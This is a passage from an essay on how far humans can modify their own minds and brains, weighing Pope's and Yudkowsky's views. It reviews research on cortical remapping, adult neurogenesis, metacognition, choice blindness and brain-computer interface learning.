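Experiments on deaf cats give more direct evidence. Cats that are deaf from early in life use part of their auditory cortex to locate things they see. When researchers cooled that part to switch it off, the cats could hardly locate things on the opposite side. Hearing cats use the same part to locate sounds. So the region was still used to locate things, but by sight instead of sound. Cooling a visual area abolished the ability to locate things by sight in both deaf and hearing cats, so the deaf cats still needed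 their visual cortex.

Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had had them since birth, and the children saw some things immediately. They even saw the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. If another function had really taken over their visual cortex, the surgery would have achieved little. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some light may have got through the cataracts before the operation.

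Makin and Krakauer's case is strong about the senses but weaker about language, where they mostly argue that the experiments leave too many other explanations open. It therefore remains possible that early blindness gives parts of the visual cortex a truly new function, but there isn't good evidence that an adult can make such a change.

### Seeing through the skin

Pope's evidence for a flexible architecture included sensory substitution. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described an early device, a dentist's chair whose back had 400 vibrating points connected to a camera. Blind people learned to recognise objects with it.

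In a later study that Makin and Krakauer discuss, people blind from birth trained for a long time with a sensory-substitution device that conveyed the shapes of bodies. The shapes activated the brain area that, in sighted people, responds to seeing bodies. This result supports Pope's view that the brain can learn from very different kinds of data, but it counts against his claim about architecture. Although the users chose to train, the existing layout of their brains largely determined where the new information went.

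### Body maps after an amputation

Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014) write in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* that for most of the twentieth century, almost all neuroscientists believed the adult nervous system was fixed. Experiments on the primary somatosensory cortex helped change that view. This strip of cortex contains a map of the body, with neighbouring fingers next to each other and the face beside the hand.

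Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated a finger from adult monkeys and found that the patch of cortex that had responded to that finger came to respond to the fingers on either side. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* explains that the change was small, so neuroscientists took about 2 millimetres to be the limit of reorganisation. Tim Pons and colleagues then studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm years before. The whole arm area, 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex, now responded to the face.

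Makin and Krakauer object that much of the remapping in such experiments appears as soon as researchers cut a nerve, before new connections could have grown, so the cortex must already have been receiving the "invading" signals. The slower changes over the following months could come from ordinary strengthening and weakening of synapses.

The way researchers draw the maps can also create the appearance of a takeover. They usually label each patch of cortex with the body part that excites it most. Suppose a patch responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger, 6 to the middle finger and 2 to the thumb. Researchers would label it "index". If the index finger goes numb, the patch's strongest response is now to the middle finger, so they relabel it "middle", even though that response is still 6.

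Brain scans can appear to show reorganisation where there may be none. When researchers numbed people's index fingers and scanned their brains, the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over the index finger's area. But when the researchers left the index finger out of the scans taken before the injection, they got a statistically identical map.

This can't explain the finding in monkeys, because their arm area really had begun to respond to the face. The new signals seem to have come through the brainstem, which lies between the spinal cord and the rest of the brain. When researchers silenced the part of the brainstem that serves the hand, the hand area of the cortex stopped responding to the face, but silencing the cortex's face area didn't stop these responses. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex did not reorganise. The monkeys' nervous systems had still changed, and a person interested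 in self-modification may not care whether the change was in the cortex.

Until recently, researchers studying human amputees had to compare them with other people. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, found maps of individual missing fingers decades after amputation, but they couldn't check what each person's map had looked like before. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, compared maps from the same people before and after amputation. Over seven years they recruited 18 people preparing for an amputation, three of whom completed the study. Each had two brain scans beforehand and more at three and six months afterwards. One returned after a year and a half, and another after five years.

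In the scanner, the participants tapped their fingers one at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation they still felt the missing hand and could try to move its fingers, which made muscles in the remaining part of the arm contract. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, recorded the responses. Schone and colleagues found that:

- the centre of activity for the hand and each finger moved no more over six months than it did in 16 people who kept their arms;
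- the detailed pattern for each finger closely matched the pattern from before the amputation, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91 at six months;
- a program that had learned to tell the fingers apart from the earlier scans could still do so in the latest ones, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent in two participants and 67 per cent in the one scanned after five years;
- lip activity did not spread into the hand area.

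In some comparisons, the patterns for different fingers became slightly less distinct, but the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. Three people is a small sample, though 26 others who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps. The scans divided the brain into cubes 2 millimetres wide, and the images were then slightly blurred, so they might miss a shift as small as the one Merzenich saw in monkeys. The scans are much better evidence against a takeover on the scale that Pons reported. They don't show that the map would stay the same without any signals, because the participants were still sending commands to the missing hand.

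*Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* provides some evidence on the other side. It describes paralysed adults after surgeons moved a tendon from the arm to the hand, so that a muscle that used to bend the elbow could produce a grip. As the patients learned the new movement over several months, the area of cortex controlling that muscle appeared to move towards the hand area. The study included only a few patients and presents the result as an indication that needs confirming. If the result holds up, learning to use a muscle in a new way can change the map more than losing an arm does.

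Few experiences alter the brain's input as drastically as losing an arm. If the brain's map of the body survives that, reading a book or practising a skill is unlikely to change it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people don't change their brain's basic architecture. It is less of a problem for Pope, because someone can learn a great deal without any change in where the map represents her fingers.

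### What practice changes

Practice, rather than extra cortex, may explain why Pearson's braille readers have sensitive fingers. Makin and Krakauer describe three people born without eyes who had an unusually good sense of touch but ordinary finger maps. In another study, blind people were initially better than sighted people at distinguishing patterns by touch, but the difference was no longer significant after up to four days of training.

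Maps can also change without being the reason a skill improves. After small strokes in the hand area of the motor cortex, monkeys that practised a fiddly task regained their dexterity, and the remaining hand area grew. Other monkeys recovered more slowly without training, even though their remaining hand area shrank.

Practice may change the brain's structure in other ways. To get a licence, London taxi drivers have to learn roughly 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three or four years. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned and tested 79 trainees at the start of their training, along with 31 men who were not trainees. Three to four years later, they retested 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all 31 of the other men.

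At the start, the three groups did not differ significantly in their brain scans, memory, education or measured intelligence. By the end, the trainees who qualified had more grey matter in the rear of the hippocampus on both sides. Grey matter is the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies and synapses. The trainees who failed and the men who never trained showed no significant change anywhere in the brain.

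Woollett and Maguire think the cause was learning the streets, not just taking the course, because the trainees who failed had been through similar training. But those who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who failed. If both groups kept to these hours throughout, their totals would be roughly 5,800 and 2,600 hours. The study therefore can't separate the effect of successful learning from that of more hours of study. The researchers acknowledge that the successful trainees may also have had brains that change more easily.

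The benefit was narrow. Both groups of trainees became better than the untrained men at judging distances between London landmarks, but those who qualified did worse than the untrained men when redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. So a person can produce a visible change in her brain by choosing what to learn, as Pope suggests, but the change may not make her a better learner in general. The enlargement of the hippocampus was also an unintended effect of the trainees' deliberate effort to learn London.

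Scans can't show what the extra grey matter consisted of. New synapses, longer branches on existing neurons, more supporting cells or even new neurons could all have contributed, and none of these would require a new learning rule.

### Eight weeks of mindfulness

Mindfulness training looks like a more direct way to change one's own mind, since people practise noticing their thoughts and feelings. The standard course in this research, mindfulness-based stress reduction, lasts eight weeks. *Mindfulness Practice and Increases in Gray Matter Density, Gray Matter Volume* describes a 2011 study by Britta Hölzel and colleagues, in which 16 people took the course and 17 waited to take it. Grey matter density increased in the left hippocampus and several other regions in those who took the course. *Interaction between Neuroanatomical and Psychological Changes after Mindfulness-Based Training* (Santarnecchi,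 D'Arista and colleagues, 2014) later reported a thicker right insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, in 23 people after the same kind of course.

Tammi Kral and colleagues (2022) did not find such effects in a much larger study, which combined two randomised trials with 218 people who had never meditated. They assigned each person to the mindfulness course, a matched health course without mindfulness, or a waiting list, and scanned everyone before and after. The mindfulness group did not change more than either of the others in grey matter volume, grey matter density or cortical thickness, whether across the whole brain or in the places where earlier studies had reported changes.

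Kral's result deserves more weight than the earlier ones, because small studies that examine many brain regions easily produce chance findings. But it doesn't show that the course had no effect on people's minds. In *Hippocampal circuits underlie improvements in self‐reported anxiety following mindfulness training*, 37 people who took the mindfulness course and 22 who took a different course reported similar reductions in stress, and structural changes in the hippocampus did not differ between the groups. People may feel and behave differently because their synapses have changed in ways that such scans can't detect. Hölzel's participants also practised for about 27 minutes a day, some 25 hours in total, far less than the thousands of hours the taxi trainees put in.

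### New neurons in adults

Adding neurons would change the brain's structure more literally than strengthening synapses does. Adult mice and rats grow new neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. In 2018, two teams studying whether adult humans do too reached opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

In *Human hippocampal neurogenesis drops sharply in children to undetectable levels in adults*, Sorrells, Paredes and colleagues (2018) examined 59 samples from dead donors and brain surgery patients. They counted cells containing two proteins that together mark young neurons, and found about 1,618 per square millimetre at birth, 293 at age one, 12 at seven and 2 at thirteen. They found none in 29 adults.

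Boldrini, Fulmore and colleagues (2018), in *Human Hippocampal Neurogenesis Persists throughout Aging*, looked for the same two proteins in whole hippocampi from 28 people who had died aged 14 to 79, none of whom had had a psychiatric or neurological illness. The researchers estimated that each person had 10,000 to 15,000 immature neurons, and this number did not fall with age.

Each team criticised the other's work, as the news agency AFP (2018) reported. Boldrini, who had used flash-frozen brains, said that the chemicals Sorrells's team used to preserve theirs might have hidden young neurons. Sorrells's colleagues replied that the cells in Boldrini's pictures did not look like young neurons. The preservatives are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sorrells's team found young neurons in children's samples and a few elsewhere in the brains of two adults. But Sorrells's team could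 still have missed rare cells, particularly if they examined only part of each hippocampus.

Ionut Dumitru and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden searched for the dividing cells that new neurons would have to come from. According to The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains*, they measured which genes were active in individual cells from six children aged five or younger, and trained an algorithm to recognise the neurons' precursors. The algorithm then found similar cells in 9 of 14 adults, the oldest of them 78. Their paper, *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (2025), also reports that these cells were in the dentate gyrus, where one would expect them.

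This makes it hard to argue that the process always stops in childhood, but it doesn't show how much continues after that. The team did not count the cells. Sorrells told The Transmitter that new neurons are probably too rare to matter, and that many of the donors had serious psychiatric conditions or brain injuries, which can affect how many cells divide. Another neuroscientist, Evgenia Salta, said some of the cells might have formed before birth and only matured later.

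*Humanised Environmental Enrichment* reports a rough estimate that adults gain 700 hippocampal neurons a day, which researchers made by measuring carbon-14 in the neurons' DNA to find out when the cells formed. *Tracking cell turnover in human brain using 15N-thymidine imaging mass spectrometry* gives a similar range of 500 to 1,200, based on counts of precursor cells, and puts this rate at less than 5 per cent of that in early childhood.

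If these estimates are right, Pearson was correct that adults add brain cells. Dumitru points out that new neurons are unusually excitable and plastic, so even a few might affect how readily the hippocampus learns. That would change a control rule, although nobody has demonstrated it in people. The new cells would still join an existing circuit, and the person can't decide where they go or what they will do there.

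## How well people know their own minds

Most people can tell when they have just guessed an answer, although nobody can feel a new neuron joining the hippocampus. Psychologists have found that people judge the accuracy of their own answers fairly well on simple tasks. People are worse at explaining why they made a choice, though the most famous experiments probably make them look worse than they are.

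### Monitoring and control

In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a model of metacognition that psychologists still use. It divides thinking into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as memorising a list of words, and the meta-level contains a simplified model of how the task is going. Nelson and Narens used "monitoring" for the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and "control" for the meta-level's influence on the object level.

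Suppose a student learning Spanish vocabulary judges that she will remember one word tomorrow and moves on, but she is less sure of the next word, so she spends another minute on it. Judging how well she knows each word is monitoring, and deciding how long to study it is control. If the extra minute fixes the word in her memory, she has made a small reflective modification, because her estimate of what she knew helped to cause a lasting change.

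The meta-level's model of a person's thinking can be wrong, which leads to poor control of that thinking. For example, a student who wrongly thinks they know what is on a page because it is easy to reread will stop studying too early. How much people can achieve by reflecting therefore depends partly on how accurately they monitor their own minds.

### Scoring confidence

The usual test is to ask people many questions and, after each answer, how sure they are. Suppose two people each get 75 out of 100 right. The first feels sure about 60 of her 75 right answers and 5 of her 25 wrong ones. The second feels sure about 72 of his right answers and 20 of his wrong ones. The second person is more confident overall, and his confidence is a poorer guide to whether he is right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses "bias" for a person's overall level of confidence and "sensitivity"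 for the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones.

Sensitivity depends on how well someone does the task. A person who guesses on every question of a two-choice test gets half the answers right by luck and has no way to know which half. To compare people fairly, researchers have to account for differences in performance, most often with a pair of measures called d′ ("d-prime") and meta-d′.

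The first measures how well someone does the task. For example, Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, showed people a grid of Xs and Os for half a second and asked which letter was more common. Saying "X" when there are more Xs is a hit, and saying "X" when there are more Os is a false alarm. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

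where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone with 77 per cent hits and 23 per cent false alarms has z values of about 0.75 and −0.75, so her d′ is 1.5.

Meta-d′ measures her confidence on the same scale. Researchers look at how well her ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones. They then work out what d′ an ideal judge, who used all the evidence behind each decision when rating confidence, would need to produce ratings that informative. Suppose the answer is 1.2. An ideal judge with a d′ of 1.2 would get only about 73 per cent of the answers right, so her confidence is less informative than it could have been. The ratio of the two is

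meta-d′ / d′ = 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8

Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.8 means she lost about a fifth of the evidence behind her decisions when she judged her confidence. The ideal value is 1, although people can score higher if they get more information after deciding, for instance by noticing that they pressed the wrong key.

In simple visual tasks, average efficiency is usually somewhat below 1. Participants in the longer of Haddara and Rahnev's two experiments got 75 per cent right on average, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) reports an average meta-d′ of 1.14 for what appear to be the same data, so the participants' efficiency was roughly 0.85. Efficiency differs between tasks, so this figure isn't a norm for humans in general. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*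 (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) found that the same people were more efficient at judging their memories than at judging what they saw.

These scores measure only a small part of self-knowledge. Koch warns that measures like meta-d′ don't automatically extend to introspection about one's strategies or values. An experimenter can check whether there were more Xs than Os, but usually has no way to check why someone took a job.

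### Is it one ability?

If people have a general talent for self-knowledge, someone who judges her memory accurately should also judge her eyesight accurately. Mazancieux and colleagues gave 181 students in Grenoble four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and completing a test of attention and working memory. Students' efficiency at judging their own performance correlated between pairs of tasks at 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six correlations were statistically reliable. Efficiency was correlated even for pairs of tasks on which the students' performance was unrelated.

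Those correlations come from a statistical model that estimates everyone's efficiency together. When the researchers calculated each student's efficiency separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25. The lower figures may mostly reflect noise in the measure, because each student did only 40 trials per task. Rahnev calculated 17 measures of metacognition from 50 trials at a time and found that two halves of the same data correlated only 0.42 on average. With measures that noisy, scores on two tasks could hardly correlate much above 0.4 even if both tasks drew on exactly the same ability.

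Other researchers have found a partial overlap. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, tested vision, memory for events, and knowledge of nutrition and of the world economy. They estimated that up to 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in metacognition was shared across domains, equivalent to correlations of about 0.4. The weakest link was between the two knowledge quizzes, even though they had the same format and difficulty. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, which covers ten tasks and several hundred people in Denmark and Poland, concludes that there is a weak general ability and separate ones for perceptual and cognitive tasks.

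Similar results hold for decisions without a right answer. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, people chose between money now and more money later in one task, and between safe payments and lotteries in another. People whose confidence was noisier in one task tended to have noisier confidence in the other, with a correlation of 0.58.

It is less clear how stable a person's efficiency is over time. In Rahnev's analysis, efficiency on one day correlated only 0.42 with efficiency on another, even with 400 trials from each day. Average confidence was much more stable, with correlations above 0.86. So a person's usual level of confidence is a lasting trait, but current tests are poor at identifying people with unusually good insight into when they are right.

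### Whether training helps

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known attempt to train this ability. Participants judged which of two images was brighter. Over eight sessions, 29 people earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, and 32 earned points for coping with harder images. The researchers adjusted the brightness to keep everyone at about 75 per cent correct. Metacognitive efficiency rose only in the group that got feedback on confidence. That group's confidence also matched its accuracy better on a memory task it hadn't trained on, but the data were inconclusive about whether the gain in efficiency transferred.

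Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed that most of the gain in efficiency came between the first test and the first training session. Efficiency then stayed roughly level, which one wouldn't expect from gradual learning. Participants had also begun earning rewards at that point, and the points system had given the confidence scale a new meaning.

Before training, the lowest of the four ratings meant "very low confidence", which a sensible person would use for a guess. The points system treated it as certainty of being wrong. Each answer earned

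1 − (accuracy − p)²

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the four ratings set p to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A person who was guessing and chose the lowest rating would average 0.5. She would average 0.72 if she called the same guesses "high confidence". The scheme therefore encouraged people to move up the scale whether or not they had gained any insight.

Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale on which the lowest rating meant a 50 per cent chance of being right. Efficiency did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one. The replication had only 18 people, whom the researchers compared with the control group from the original study, so its result isn't conclusive. Carpenter and colleagues had also run simulations in which simply raising everyone's confidence lowered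 efficiency. Still, it is hard to credit the training without a steady gain over eight sessions.

Haddara and Rahnev found similar results in two larger experiments, one lasting a day with 443 people and the other lasting a week with 60 people in the final analysis. After every trial, they told about half the participants whether they had been right. Feedback did not improve sensitivity in either experiment, but it brought people's overall confidence closer to their actual performance. Practice alone may produce some of this improvement. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people underestimated themselves by 14.5 points before a task and by 6.3 points afterwards, and the gap shrank significantly both with and without feedback.

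People can therefore learn fairly easily that they are generally too confident or not confident enough. Learning to sense which particular answers are wrong seems much harder. Asking again does help. In *Think twice*, people's second rating of their confidence in the same decision was more informative than their first. A second rating takes only a few seconds and makes better use of the ability people already have.

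### The reasons people give

People can know that an answer is probably right without knowing what led them to it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected them.

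Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would, by applying common-sense theories about why people choose things. Most people believe that knitting and softness matter in stockings and that position doesn't, so the shoppers said the same. On this view, people's explanations are often correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case. Nisbett and Wilson limited their claim to the processes that produce a judgement, and accepted that people know a great deal about what they are feeling, attending to and planning.

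The stocking experiment shows that people can miss a cause of their own behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they know nothing about how they chose. The effect of position was visible only across many shoppers, each of whom chose once. Perhaps people tended to examine the pairs from left to right, and the last pair felt softer to them. A shopper who said "this one felt softest" would then have been right that the feeling led to the choice, but unaware that the pair's position had affected the feeling.

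### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tried to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

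According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported the swap at the time in 13 per cent of these trials. Even when Johansson and colleagues included everyone who later said they had noticed something odd, the figure was no more than about a quarter. In most of the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wasn't wearing any.

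Other researchers have repeated the effect with different materials, but detection rates vary widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent of those between sad faces. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people rated how sympathetic they found something, then saw altered versions of their ratings. They detected about 40 per cent of the changes, improving with practice from 35 per cent for the first to 47 per cent for the third.

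The rate also depends on what counts as noticing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10 per cent of the adolescents objected at the time, but about 56 per cent said afterwards that they had noticed. Some may have noticed but been too embarrassed to accuse an adult of a mistake, while others may not have noticed but said they had once they knew there had been a trick. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they sometimes register a swap without reporting it. The 13 per cent is therefore probably too low an estimate of how often people register the change at any level, though it is a fair measure of how often they report it unprompted.

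A false explanation can also have lasting effects. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people come to like the rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice. Other researchers have reported similar shifts in political attitudes. In these cases, people's mistaken beliefs about what they preferred seem to help change what they prefer. This is close to reflective modification, although people neither intend the change nor know that it is happening.

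### What better questions can recover

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated Johansson's experiment but added an interview for some of the choices. A trained interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing and describe what they had looked at, felt and done, without suggesting answers. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases. By Petitmengin's count, the figure in the original experiment was about 20 per cent. She concluded that people usually lack access to how they decide, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued, but can gain it with the right effort.

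The interview clearly helped people detect the swapped photograph, but it is less clear whether it helped them understand why they had chosen the original. Someone who spends several minutes going over a choice also has time to memorize the chosen face, and that alone could help her spot the wrong photograph. She might remember which face she picked without knowing why she picked it. An equally long conversation about the face, with no questions about the act of choosing, would be a useful comparison.

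Adam Morris and colleagues tested people's knowledge of their reasons more directly, using choices between options with several features. Suppose a woman chooses between many pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. From her choices, researchers can estimate how much weight she gave each feature, such as 60 per cent to rent, 30 to size and 10 to distance. If she reported a split of about 50, 40 and 10, she would be close, while a report of 10, 10 and 80 would suggest that she had no idea what was driving her choices. Morris and his colleagues found that people's reports matched the estimated weights fairly well.

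This doesn't contradict the stockings experiment, because the conditions were very different. A person comparing flats can see the features, expects them to matter and makes many choices, whereas the shoppers had no reason to suspect what was influencing them. But people can also report their weights correctly without introspecting, since almost anyone would guess that rent matters. A report is good evidence of self-knowledge only if it matches the person's own weights better than a stranger's guess would.

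These experiments suggest that people can often report what they considered in a deliberate choice and how much it mattered to them. But they are poor at noticing influences they didn't consider, and they rarely notice when they are guessing at their own reasons.

### Reasons and mechanisms

Even a perfect report of someone's reasons would reveal very little about her brain. The weights in the example describe a pattern in her choices, and many different arrangements of neurons could produce that pattern. She could know that rent counted twice as much as size without knowing that she had neurons, let alone where in her brain the comparison took place.

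According to Koch, people can say a good deal about their goals, commitments and strategies, but have little direct access to how they recognise a face, form a grammatical sentence or make a fine movement. Their accounts of their goals, commitments and strategies are also partly reconstructions, and what they say they value can vary with the context.

Knowing that you give too little weight to rent is enough to let you stop overpaying for flats, but it doesn't let you change how quickly your synapses strengthen. Evidence that people know their reasons therefore does little to undermine Yudkowsky's argument that humans can't rewrite the machinery they think with.

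Accurate confidence judgements say little about whether people know how their minds work. A person can sense that an answer is shaky without knowing why, just as a driver can feel a car pulling to the left without knowing which part has worn. Confidence can also be misleading. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews many experiments in which changing what people see makes them more confident but no more accurate. People in these experiments are responding to cues that usually accompany correct answers, and can't directly perceive how reliable their own visual systems are.

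### How often people reflect

Almost all these experiments measure what people can do when asked. Requesting a confidence rating after every answer shows how well people can monitor themselves, but not whether they would do so unprompted. The difference can be large. Most people in Petitmengin's interviews detected the swap with an interviewer's help, but most of Johansson's participants, who had no such help, did not.

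Megan Jordano and Dayna Touron (2018) reviewed three kinds of research for evidence of how often people's thoughts are metacognitive. In studies of self-regulated learning, people decide what to study and when to stop, so their choices give clues about what they are monitoring. In think-aloud studies, people say whatever passes through their minds as they work. In studies of mind-wandering, researchers interrupt people at unpredictable moments to ask what they were just thinking about. The researchers were looking for distraction, but some of the thoughts people report are metacognitive because they are about how well they are doing or how hard the task is.

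Each method can mislead. People may monitor themselves in ways that don't show in what they study. People who think aloud report only what they can put into words, and talking may change how they think. Interrupting people to ask about their thoughts captures only a single moment, and doing so repeatedly may make them more self-conscious than usual. An estimate of how often people reflect is therefore meaningful only when the task and method are reported with it.

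Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to contact 2,250 adults at random moments and ask what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. They were thinking about something else 46.9 per cent of the time. This figure was at least 30 per cent for every activity except making love.

The 47 per cent figure suggests that people often don't control where their attention goes. A student whose thoughts drift halfway down a page can't decide to reread it until she notices that they have drifted. But the figure doesn't measure how much of their waking lives people spend reflecting. A woman who works out why she lost her temper that morning while she is washing up counts as mind-wandering, although she is thinking about her own mind. Someone absorbed in a game of tennis may not be reflecting at all, but she counts as focused.

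The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) goes further and describes mind-wandering as a loss of mental autonomy, by which he means the ability to control one's own thinking, including stopping a train of thought. In his view, most of what we call conscious thought is an automatic process that people don't direct and often can't interrupt, because they don't realise at the time that they could. Their autonomy comes and goes throughout the day, returning when they notice that their minds have wandered.

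Metzinger argues persuasively that mental control is intermittent, but not every wandering thought is a loss of control. People sometimes let their minds drift on purpose, such as during a dull meeting, and can come back when someone says their name. A person can also act on a decision long after she has stopped thinking about it. If she decides on reflection to check her work before sending it, and the check becomes a habit, that decision continues to affect what she does on days when she never reflects at all.

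## How far people control their own neural activity, thoughts and habits

People might be able to control neurons they can't perceive, just as a driver can steer a car without knowing how the steering works. Researchers test this with brain-computer interfaces, which record neural activity and use it to move something, such as a cursor on a screen. They choose which activity moves the cursor, then see whether the person or animal learns to produce it.

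### What monkeys can learn in a day

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, had two rhesus monkeys move a cursor using signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. Some signals tended to rise together, while others rose as their neighbours fell, presumably because of how the neurons were connected. The researchers worked out these correlations each day and found that about ten underlying patterns captured most of them. They called the range of activity that fits these patterns the intrinsic manifold.

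For example, suppose two neurons in a monkey's brain always fire at the same rate, between 10 and 30 pulses a second, and a cursor rises when their combined rate is above 40 and falls when it is below 40. If the experimenter reverses this rule, the monkey can still steer with its old firing patterns, using high rates to lower the cursor and low rates to raise it. But if the cursor's speed depends on the difference between the two rates, the cursor won't move until one neuron fires faster than the other, which never happens naturally.

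Sadtler and colleagues made both kinds of change with the full set of signals. Each day the monkeys used an easy rule for a few hundred trials, and then the researchers switched to a new one. The monkeys regained good control when the new rule used patterns within the manifold, but mostly stayed poor at the task when it needed patterns outside the manifold. The researchers had matched the two kinds of rule for how much they disrupted performance at first and how much each neuron's activity would have to change, so neither can explain the result. The monkeys also didn't get better at learning new rules over the course of the study, whereas Harlow's monkeys did with new pairs of objects.

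The changes the monkeys did learn may have been fairly superficial. Other analyses of this sort of short-term learning suggest that monkeys keep a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and learn to use them for different movements.

### What changes with longer practice

Five years later, Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys more time to learn a rule that required patterns of neural activity outside their existing repertoire. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that the monkeys learned to control the cursor after about a week of practice, with some coaching. New patterns had appeared, and the researchers knew these patterns moved the cursor because they had set the rule that turned activity into movement.

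So a limit seen in one afternoon may disappear after a week of practice. One of the researchers, Steven Chase, thinks long practice builds new synaptic connections. This is plausible, but the experiment measured neurons' firing, not their synapses. It is also hard to be sure the patterns were completely new, because a monkey might have thought about an unrelated movement, such as wiggling its toes, that already produced the right activity but that the researchers had never recorded.

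Practice can also change an animal's neural activity in ways that last after it returns to its old task. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after monkeys had learned a new rule, the neural activity they used for a familiar rule became better suited to the new one, and they got no worse at the familiar one.

The order of patterns seems to be harder to change. In a 2025 study, Oby and colleagues asked monkeys to produce natural sequences of neural activity backwards. For example, a monkey whose activity normally passes through patterns A, B and C can produce all three, but now had to produce them in the order C, B, A. The monkeys could not do this even after extended practice, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). Carnegie Mellon University adds that seeing their activity on a screen and being offered a reward did not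 help.

Aaron Batista, who helped lead the research, called it "nearly impossible" for the monkeys to depart from these sequences. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes only that the sequences cannot change rapidly. This is the safer conclusion, because monkeys had also seemed unable to produce new patterns until they practised them for a week.

### People who control single neurons

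People can describe their strategies, so it is easier to find out how they control an interface. Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* describes an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues with 12 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers showed each patient about 100 pictures of things that patient cared about, and chose four neurons that each responded strongly to a different picture. The patient then saw two of those four pictures blended together and tried to make one fade in. A computer adjusted the blend according to how the neurons fired.

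*On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010) reports that patients could raise the firing of some neurons while lowering that of others, and that they succeeded in about 70 per cent of trials. They thought about Marilyn Monroe, for example, or said her name aloud, and a neuron that already responded to her fired more, without their having to select it. Many patients could do this on their first attempt, so it needn't have changed their brains in any lasting way.

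In *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex* (2019), Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues tested how far a woman paralysed from the neck down could control the firing of a neuron in an area involved in planning movements. The neuron fired more when she tried to move her wrist towards one target than towards the opposite one. The researchers then required her to make it fire less for the first target and more for the second. At first she succeeded in only 21 per cent of trials, worse than guessing, because she was mostly still aiming at the target she saw. In the third session she discovered that she could aim the opposite way, and her success rate rose to 84 per cent.

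The researchers also recorded neurons that had no effect on the cursor. Of the 91 that had distinguished between the targets, 80 reversed their preferences too. She had therefore changed what she was trying to do, and this changed the activity of a large group of neurons. She failed at a task the researchers designed so that no such strategy could solve it, but she had only about an hour. With more time she might have succeeded, as Oby's monkeys did.

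This was only one person, but a later experiment with healthy volunteers had a similar result. In *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, a scanner measured activity in brain regions that support navigation, and people moved a figure through a virtual world by changing that activity. When the researchers changed how brain activity moved the figure, people regained control only if the new rule fit the natural patterns of their brain activity.

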